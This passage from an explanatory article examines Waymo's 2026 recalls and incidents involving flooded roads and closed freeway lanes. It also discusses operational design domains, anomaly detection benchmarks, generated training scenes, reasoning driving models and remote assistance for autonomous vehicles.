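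In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report. Waymo had said it was working on additional software safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. No amended report describing a final remedy had become public by the end of November 2026.

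The interim fix proved incomplete. During heavy rain in Atlanta in May, at least one Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. On 20 May, another repeatedly drove the journalist Rachael Knudsen through flooded streets and then left her stranded. AccuWeather reported that Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texan cities after these incidents and forecasts of more rain. The April restrictions concerned faster roads, so they may not have covered these streets.

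### Closed ramps and coned-off lanes

A closed road may have a good surface. Waymo's next recall covered 3,871 vehicles with software to drive on freeways without a human. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 incidents. In Phoenix, one Waymo on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction.

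In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. Waymo is less definite about the Bay Area, where, according to its NHTSA filing, the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These are different mistakes, though either may put a car in the same lane. A car that detects the cones but moves between them to avoid something else has recognised the closure and given it too little weight.

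Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up" (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The car may have missed all of these, or it may have detected them and given something else priority, and a passenger can't tell which.

This time, Waymo's remedy changed how its cars respond. Between 16 and 29 June, it installed software that was better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The update also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also took steps to better identify planned construction zones and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

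#### The same problem in the autumn

The problem continued after the new software was introduced. Waymo reported eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The 9 November incidents came three days after the company changed its operating limits to keep its cars away from freeway closures (Infobae, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 incidents.

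On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The department said the latest incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then took its robotaxis off freeways in every state. On 19 November, it filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles but still had no final remedy.

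The DMV also cited an incident on 6 November on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, describes a video of a Waymo trying to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The car had to infer from the police's behaviour that it should stay behind them, since the asphalt was fine and no map could have marked the road as closed.

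A second recall on 19 November concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. An instruction to stop still applies when a van blocks the view of the officer, so a car has to retain the instruction as well as recognise it. Waymo had finished updating the software to fix this on 6 November.

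### San Francisco under water

On 18 November, 58.7 millimetres of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, close to the city's average for the whole month. Waymo had monitored the forecast and reduced its fleet, but it did not stop the service until about 11 a.m., when some of its cars were already stuck. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said that at least five Waymos had got stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One blocked the shallower lane at the corner of Oak and Cole Streets. Another stopped with a passenger at a flooded junction, and remote staff took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane.

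These cars may have made the opposite mistake from the one in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described them as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. A car that stops at the edge of a flood protects its passenger, unlike one that drives in and stalls, though the stopped car may block an ambulance. The two can look alike in a video, and there is no known official filing on the day's events. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, relies entirely on press reports.

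If the cars did stop deliberately, the incidents are examples of the harm counted as *S* in the earlier calculation. A lower threshold for stopping keeps more cars out of deep water but leaves more of them in other people's way. Better depth estimates would reduce both kinds of mistake.

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the flooding expected from the next storm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

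### Earlier cases: wet concrete, chains and gates

In August 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, got stuck in wet concrete at a construction site in San Francisco. The incident became a popular example of a system failing to recognize what is and isn't a road, but a photograph cannot show whether the software missed signs of the roadworks, classified the wet surface as dry, or detected the danger and drove on. The Waymo filings are a reason to take the last possibility seriously. If the error lay in how the software weighed a closure against its planned route, better recognition of wet concrete might not have fixed the problem.

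NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers collisions between Waymo vehicles and chains, gates and similar barriers across otherwise usable roads. None of the collisions caused an injury. The recall applied to software in use before a release of 7 November 2024, so the remedy was apparently new software rather than a list of gates to avoid. A chain is thin, and a map may show the road continuing beyond it, but recognising chains in general would help at entrances that nobody has mapped.

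### Which fixes changed the rule

Two conditions have to hold before a robotaxi should drive onto a stretch of road. In simplified form, they are

(place, conditions) is in *A*, and *f*(*x*) = "usable"

Here *A* is the set of places and conditions in which the company allows its cars to drive, which engineers call the operational design domain. The software applies a rule, *f*, to what the car's sensors detect, *x*. A company can fix a problem by shrinking *A* or by changing *f*. Shrinking *A* keeps the car away from places where the rule may fail, but it does not improve the rule.

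| Problem | Changes to where or when cars drive | Changes to how cars respond | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded faster roads, April 2026 | Weather limits and map changes | Software safeguards in development | Cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta in May |
| Freeway construction, April to June 2026 | Temporary freeway restrictions and better identification of planned construction | Better recognition, higher priority and lower speed | Eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November |
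| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Narrower limits, then no driverless freeway trips | In development | Three incidents after the narrower limits |
| Officers directing traffic, autumn 2026 | None reported | Software update completed on 6 November | No results published |
| San Francisco flooding, November 2026 | Service pauses | None reported | The company paused earlier for the next storm |

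For the floods, every change that Waymo has described in detail concerns *A*. This partly supports Daylight's suspicion that the industry handles surprises one at a time, although a weather limit is broader than a list of flooded streets. It covers streets that have never flooded, but it also keeps cars off many streets they could have used safely.

The June software is different because it slows the car when it may be in a construction zone. This rule needs no list of zones, so it can apply to one that opened a minute ago. Incidents continued, but the rule may still have prevented some, since nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures the cars would have entered without it. The autumn cases may also have involved unfamiliar layouts. Waymo told reporters that they arose in "unusual circumstances" but did not describe them.

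Changing the rule also hasn't settled the related problem of stopped school buses, whose flashing red lights temporarily close the road to other traffic. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars had been passing such buses, and NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

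The only sure fix in the table is to stay away completely, since a car that never uses freeways cannot enter a closed lane on one. That may well be right for a company that has not yet found a better rule, but it isn't evidence that the system has learned to recognise a closed road.

### Waymo's crash record and human drivers

These failures come from a large service. By the spring of 2026, Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week, and by November it was carrying passengers in 15 metropolitan areas. The company says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The figures express

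reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crash rate / human crash rate)

so an 82% reduction means that Waymo's rate is 18% of the human one. In June, Waymo's safety page gave a reduction of 92% for crashes involving pedestrians, as Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reported. That is a rate about 12.5 times lower.

Waymo produces these comparisons itself and has a commercial interest in the result. The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. A fair comparison needs people driving on similar roads in similar conditions, but Waymo takes its cars off the road in bad storms while many people keep driving.

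That difference is probably too small to explain the result. Suppose people do 1% of their driving in severe storms and crash five times as often in them. Their average crash rate would then be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04 times their rate in other weather, so leaving out the storms would lower the average by only about 4%, far less than 82%. Other differences, such as the types of road, could matter more.

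Evidence from outside the company gives Waymo's claim some support. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year, but Waymo had also put more cars on the road. The newspaper also found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymos caused no injuries. These findings do not confirm that the cars are safer than people, but they fit Waymo's claim better than the accident count alone does.

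A robotaxi fleet can have a low crash rate and still handle closed roads poorly. None of the 11 autumn closed-lane incidents involved a collision, so they don't add to the crash count. The San Antonio accident caused no injuries because the car was empty. The DMV still had good reason to act, because there were workers on foot in the construction zones and a later incident could have killed one of them.

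People also drive into floods, often knowingly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has long reported that more than half of the country's flood-related drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous floodwater. A human driver who recognises the water but misjudges whether the car can get through has made much the same mistake as the Waymo in San Antonio, and few people would conclude that the driver lacks the concept of a road.

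The drowning figure is no basis for comparing how well people and robotaxis handle floods, though, because it is a share of deaths, not the chance that a driver who reaches a flooded street will enter it. Waymo has one clear advantage in that it can withdraw all its cars from a city before a storm, while a mayor can only ask residents to stay at home.

### Why incident reports cannot give a success rate

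To measure how well a system handles closed lanes, one needs to know how many it met:

success rate = 1 − *F* / *N*

Waymo reported 11 failures at closed lanes in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The recall reports don't include the number of closed lanes its cars encountered, so the success rate can't be calculated. It would be 50% with 22 encounters, 99% with 1,100, and 99.99% with 110,000.

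The number of trips is a poor substitute for the number of closures encountered. At half a million a week, Waymo would have provided about 2.9 million trips in those 40 days, or about 260,000 for each reported incident. But many trips never used a freeway, and most of those that did presumably met no closure, so dividing by all trips would understate how often the system fails when it meets one.

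*F* is uncertain too. A California State Assembly document quotes a warning that many people would not think to call 911 when a driverless car fails. Reported failures were concentrated on downtown streets, at junctions and on bus and cycle routes. Those streets may be harder for the cars, but they also have more witnesses. Someone is more likely to film a robotaxi stuck in a flooded junction than one that turns around on an empty street.

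The incidents are not all independent. Seven Waymos entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on the same day in May, and five had done so in Phoenix on one day in April. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake at the same set of cones, whereas a human driver who misreads the cones doesn't make every other driver misread them. The 13 incidents in the June recall may therefore represent only a few different situations that the software could not handle.

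Pausing the service during a storm also prevents anyone from learning whether Waymo's cars would have stopped at the right puddles. The company could still test them with a person at the wheel, and it said in November that it would continue freeway testing that way.

California's DMV wants evidence that Waymo's driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back onto the state's freeways. Waymo would have to count the closures its cars handled correctly, including ones they had never encountered before, as well as recent failures, because even a short list of failures would not be enough evidence.

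## Listing permitted conditions and detecting unfamiliar ones

In November 2026, Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways because it did not yet have a better rule for closed lanes. Keeping a car away from conditions it may mishandle is the simplest way to use a system whose concept of "road" has gaps. Developers can also have the software check for unfamiliar scenes, add more rare scenes to its training data, or use a model that reasons in words before the car acts. If the car still can't handle a situation, it can stop and a person can help remotely.

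### The operational design domain

*J3016* (2021), a standard vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering society SAE International, defines a system's operational design domain as the conditions in which it is "specifically designed to function". These can include places, weather, times of day and road features. In one example, a vehicle drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

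A developer can choose the roads on which the car may drive, and then needs a rule only for those roads, not for everything that might count as a road. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually called ISO 34503, gives developers a common structure for recording that decision. It divides conditions into scenery, environmental conditions such as weather, and dynamic elements such as traffic. Scenery includes the type of drivable area and its surface.

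An earlier British specification uses the same two headings. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) lists motorways, radial roads, distributor roads, minor roads, slip roads, parking and shared space as types of drivable area. "Drivable area" is broader than "road" because some automated shuttles run on pedestrian paths. It also covers car parks, which the House of Lords held were not normally roads.

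Khastgir divides surfaces into loose (gravel, earth or sand), segmented (such as cobblestones) and uniform (such as asphalt). The surface may also be icy, snowy, wet or flooded, have standing water or a mirage, or be contaminated with leaves, oil or mud. FAME's *Drivable area surface* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, presents a similar list as the current consensus.

Seven types of area, three types of surface and seven surface conditions make 147 combinations, even if only one condition applies at a time. Each combination covers any number of streets, including ones nobody has built yet. An operational design domain written this way is therefore a rule rather than a list of streets, though people chose all its terms.

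The specification includes a real example from the Capri project, which tested a vehicle in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The project's domain allowed shared spaces with segmented or uniform surfaces, but not loose ones. It excluded flooding but allowed standing water in "small depths only" and rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour.

Even these limits are ambiguous. The checklist doesn't define a "small" depth, and a second version of the same definition, written in sentences, omits the depth limit. Whether rain is within the limit depends on the period over which it is measured. The 58.7 millimetres that fell on San Francisco on 18 November 2026 flooded streets, but averaged over the whole day they come to 2.4 millimetres an hour, which is "light rain" on Khastgir's scale and well within Capri's limit. Khastgir requires developers to state the measurement period, and warns that rain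 at the car's exact position can be much heavier than the average.

Developers also have to decide how to treat conditions that the definition doesn't mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two options in a related standard, ASAM OpenODD. A restrictive definition excludes unlisted conditions, and a permissive one includes them. Wet concrete is not on Khastgir's list of surfaces, so a restrictive definition would exclude it. That only helps if the car can tell that the surface ahead isn't permitted.

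### Noticing that the car has left its domain

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents conditions as a list of values, one for each attribute, such as the type of road or the number of pedestrians. The car is inside its domain when the list of actual values around it, *a*, is in the permitted set *A*. But the software has only an estimate of those values, *â*, so it can only check whether *â* is in *A*. If the water is 30 centimetres deep and the software estimates 3, the car may leave its domain without warning, even if the written limit is clear.

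The standards largely leave this problem to the developer. ISO accepts that in practice no definition will cover everything a car may meet, so it calls for a fallback when the car leaves its domain, but it leaves requirements for monitoring the conditions out of scope. University of York guidance also requires the vehicle to detect when its permitted conditions no longer hold and to reach a safe state.

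Under SAE's definitions, a Level 4 system, which needs no human driver on standby, must bring itself to a "minimal risk condition". This is a stable stop, preferably out of traffic but in the lane if necessary. The system must also determine when a change is serious enough to require this stop. A car designed for clearly marked lanes doesn't need to stop for a short stretch of faded paint if it can follow its map or the vehicle in front.

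Level 5 systems have no operational design domain, but SAE International doesn't expect them to drive through floods, glare ice or white-out snowstorms that a typical driver could not manage. They would pull over and wait. So even a car with no listed limits would have to recognise an impassable flood.

### Two scores for unfamiliar scenes

A classifier's own confidence supplies a cheap test of familiarity. The network turns its scores for the labels into probabilities, much as CLIP does for captions. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, use these probabilities as the starting point for a more elaborate detector. If *p*ₖ is the probability of label *k*, the unfamiliarity of a pixel is

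1 − (the largest *p*ₖ)

A pixel with a 99% probability of being road thus scores 0.01. Engineers call this method maximum softmax probability.

The alternative is to measure how far the representation *z* lies from the representations of known examples. The Mahalanobis distance *d* does this and, like Stanley's comparison of colours, allows for how much the examples vary:

*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

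where *μ* is the average of the examples and Σ describes their spread.

The invented network that classified a canal as a road can illustrate both. It represented the ground by its smoothness and continuity. Suppose longer training has multiplied all its scores by five, which raises its confidence without changing its answers. The two roads in its training data have an average smoothness of 0.75 and an average continuity of 0.85, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.05. For simplicity, the distances ignore any correlation between smoothness and continuity.

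| Scene | Probability of "road" | Unfamiliarity by confidence | Unfamiliarity by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street (in training) | 98.9% | 0.011 | 1.41 |
| Cobbled lane (in training) | 88.1% | 0.119 | 1.41 |
| Gravel track (new) | 81.8% | 0.182 | 1.94 |
| Canal (new) | 99.5% | 0.005 | 2.40 |

The network assigns higher confidence to the canal than to any of the three real roads. A confidence threshold that flagged the canal would therefore flag all three roads too, while a distance threshold of 2.2 would flag only the canal.

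Confidence fails here because the probabilities have to add up to 1 over the labels on the list. They measure how much better "road" fits than "not road", and the canal has a lot of what the network looks for in a road. The distance score does better, but a new motorway with the same two measurements as the canal would also score 2.40. (ALVINN's reconstruction error avoided part of this problem, because it compared whole images.)

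### Results on road-scene benchmarks

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) introduced a benchmark of photographs with animals, odd vehicles and other things that ordinary street datasets lack. A detector gives every pixel an unfamiliarity score, and two metrics summarize the results. Average precision is high if the highest-scoring pixels belong to anomalies. The false-positive rate is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

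| Method | Average precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 28.0% | 72.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0% | 87.0% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3% | 2.0% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6% | 2.5% |

The distance score did worse than confidence on these pictures but better on another set, which shows objects lying on German streets. There its average precision was 55%, against 30% for confidence. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) concludes that both methods, designed for whole images, carry over poorly to single pixels.

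Newer detectors are much better. Many learn from artificial anomalies, which researchers make by cutting objects out of other photographs and pasting them into street scenes. LARAD also builds on a pretrained DINO network. But if a false-positive rate of 2.5% carried over to normal driving, a detector would still wrongly flag 25,000 pixels in an ordinary million-pixel picture. A car that braked for every such patch would be unusable, so the software has to tolerate some unfamiliarity.

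#### Familiar objects in the wrong place

Mu and colleagues argue that detectors trained on pasted objects learn a shortcut, reacting to unusual texture instead of unusual placement. A traffic cone that is harmless on the verge is a warning in the lane, though it looks the same. The team therefore made more than 6,000 training images by moving objects already in the Cityscapes photographs, such as those on the roadside, onto the road. People then removed images in which the objects floated or had the wrong perspective.

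This is closer to what went wrong with Waymo's cars at closed freeway lanes. Cones, signs and asphalt are all familiar to a robotaxi, and what matters is how workers have arranged them. However, the new training had a drawback. On a set of small obstacles, LARAD's average precision was 78%, against 94% for a rival called PixOOD. Mu and colleagues attribute this to their detector's reliance on layout. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies, PixOOD scored only 69%, so which detector is best depends heavily on the kind of anomaly.

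#### Weather and floodwater

Most older benchmarks show scenes in clear weather. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collected 468 pictures of 48 kinds of anomaly from the internet, 218 of them in conditions such as fog, darkness or sandstorms. Leading detectors did markedly worse on these. Training on more realistic artificial anomalies, together with a new scoring method, raised the average precision of existing systems by about five percentage points across several benchmarks. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tested 3D perception in 52 real driving scenes, including rain and snow, and found that unseen objects remain a major challenge.

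In Xia and colleagues' benchmark, an object counts as an anomaly only if hitting it would affect the car. This sensibly excludes the crumpled newspaper in Daylight's example. But the anomalies are obstacles, animals and unusual vehicles, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a detector can recognise deep water or wet concrete.

The car also doesn't always get unfamiliar scenes wrong. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses Indian streets to test monitors built from Cityscapes pictures. A good monitor should flag those streets as unfamiliar, yet the network trained on German streets still found most of the road in them. In San Antonio, by contrast, the Waymo detected possible floodwater but drove on. An alarm is useful only if the car also has a sensible rule for what to do next.

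### Collecting and generating rare scenes

Developers can make unfamiliar scenes familiar to a system by adding them to its training data. Xu and colleagues published 4,021 short segments of rare driving situations from Waymo's logs. Comparing a system's path only with the one the car took would be a poor test in such scenes, because there may be several good ways around, for example, a falling scooter. People therefore rated possible paths, and a system scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly. This means a system can get credit for a safe manoeuvre that no driver happened to make. The scoring does not test what would happen if the car followed the new path, because the recorded traffic can't react to it.

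Some situations are too rare or dangerous to collect data on. *The Waymo World Model* (2026) describes a system that generates artificial driving scenes with camera images and matching lidar data. It adapts Genie 3, a general world-generating model from Google DeepMind that learned from a large and varied collection of video. Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, altering the road layout or giving the simulated car different commands. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street.

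Whether such scenes extend the car's rule or only lengthen its list depends on what happens with other kinds of scene. Suppose that engineers add generated elephants and tornadoes to the training data and keep real mudslides out of it. They could then measure two gains:

gain on the list = accuracy on elephants after training − accuracy before

gain beyond the list = accuracy on mudslides after training − accuracy before

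If the car gets better only at handling elephants, the generator has added one more situation it can handle. If the car also gets better at handling mudslides, it has learned something more general, perhaps not to drive towards moving ground. Waymo's announcement did not include this comparison.

The answer probably depends on how varied the examples are, as it did for the image networks that Uselis and colleagues tested. A generator is well suited to making new combinations of features. Ten thousand examples of elephants on the same sunny street would probably help much less than a few hundred examples of obstacles with different sizes, speeds and surfaces.

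Generated scenes have another weakness, which is that the generator also learned from a finite collection. It can produce water that looks right but get the depth, the current or the buoyancy of the car wrong. A car that practised in a simulator where floodwater never lifts the wheels would learn that floods are safe. Waymo published its simulated flooded street two months before the accident in San Antonio, which shows that a company can generate a hazard without having a car that handles it. The accident doesn't show that the simulations were useless, since nobody outside the company knows whether engineers used them to set the car's response to water.

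### Models that reason before acting

Marcus thought that a driver who has rarely encountered a parade could still work out what to do. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an attempt to give a driving system something like this ability. The model takes in camera images and produces a short explanation of what it should do, such as slow down because a worker is waving from the kerb, followed by a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds. NVIDIA released an open version, Alpamayo 1, in January 2026.

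To train it, the team built a dataset of driving scenes with explanations that link each decision to its causes. AI models wrote many of the explanations, and people checked or wrote others. A later training stage rewarded the model for good explanations, good paths and agreement between the two.

On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only a path. Accuracy here meant how closely the planned path matched the one a human driver took, which isn't quite the same as safety. The model responded in about a tenth of a second, during which a car at 72 km/h travels two metres, and NVIDIA also tried it on city streets. These gains are useful, but they were reported by NVIDIA, which makes the model.

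According to NVIDIA, the final stage of training raised the agreement between explanations and paths by 37%. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 62% to 85%, for example, would count as 37%.

#### Whether the reasons drive the action

Agreement between the explanation and the path doesn't prove that the explanation caused the path. The model might decide to brake from the pictures alone and then produce a suitable reason, much as a person can brake by reflex and explain it afterwards. The higher accuracy doesn't prove this either, because learning to explain scenes could improve the model's representations even if the words had no effect while it was driving.

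An experiment could separate these possibilities. Let *x* be the scene, *r* the model's explanation and *r*′ a different one that researchers put in its place. They would then compare

path(*x*, *r*) with path(*x*, *r*′)

Researchers can test whether the words control the car's decision to stop by replacing "the lane is flooded" with "the lane is clear" and checking whether the car drives on. The result would be close to the kind of evidence Freiesleben asks for.

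Engineers can't rely on the car's explanation to find out why it made a mistake if the explanation has no influence on its driving. But if the explanation completely determines the driving, one wrong sentence could send the car into the water even though its cameras had detected the flood. A safer design might let the explanation make the car more cautious but never less cautious.

Beger and colleagues' puzzles give another reason for caution, because models that could state the right rule often failed to follow it on a related task. A driving model could likewise explain correctly why cars should not enter closed lanes and then fail to recognise a closed lane. Reasoning in words still has an advantage over the other methods, because a rule such as "Do not drive where workers are standing" applies to layouts that nobody has photographed, and an engineer can add it without collecting pictures.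 The rule only works if the rest of the system can find the workers.

### Remote assistance

When a car stops because it cannot resolve a situation, a person elsewhere can look through its cameras and send it information or a new route. SAE International calls this remote assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes. During remote assistance, the system on board keeps doing all the driving.

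One of SAE's examples is almost the same as Daylight's. A car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant identifies it as an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another example, the assistant draws a path around unannounced roadworks. In both cases the human's concept covers a situation that the car's does not, so the car needs only the narrower ability to recognise that it is stuck.

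Remote assistance depends on the car detecting that it needs help. A car that confidently mistakes a canal for a road will not send a request, so remote assistance fails whenever the detectors that trigger it fail. It also needs a working connection. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) treats the connection as one component of the operational design domain, so a car that depends on remote help may have to stay out of places with poor reception.

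Help can also run short when many cars need it at once. Suppose that a fleet has 1,000 cars, that each asks for help once every ten hours, and that each request takes three minutes. The number of assistants busy at any time is, on average,

100 requests per hour × 3/60 of an hour = 5

If a storm makes every car request help twice an hour, the number rises to 100. Unless the company has that many people ready, cars will wait in the road. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) describes something similar. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them, but some asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.
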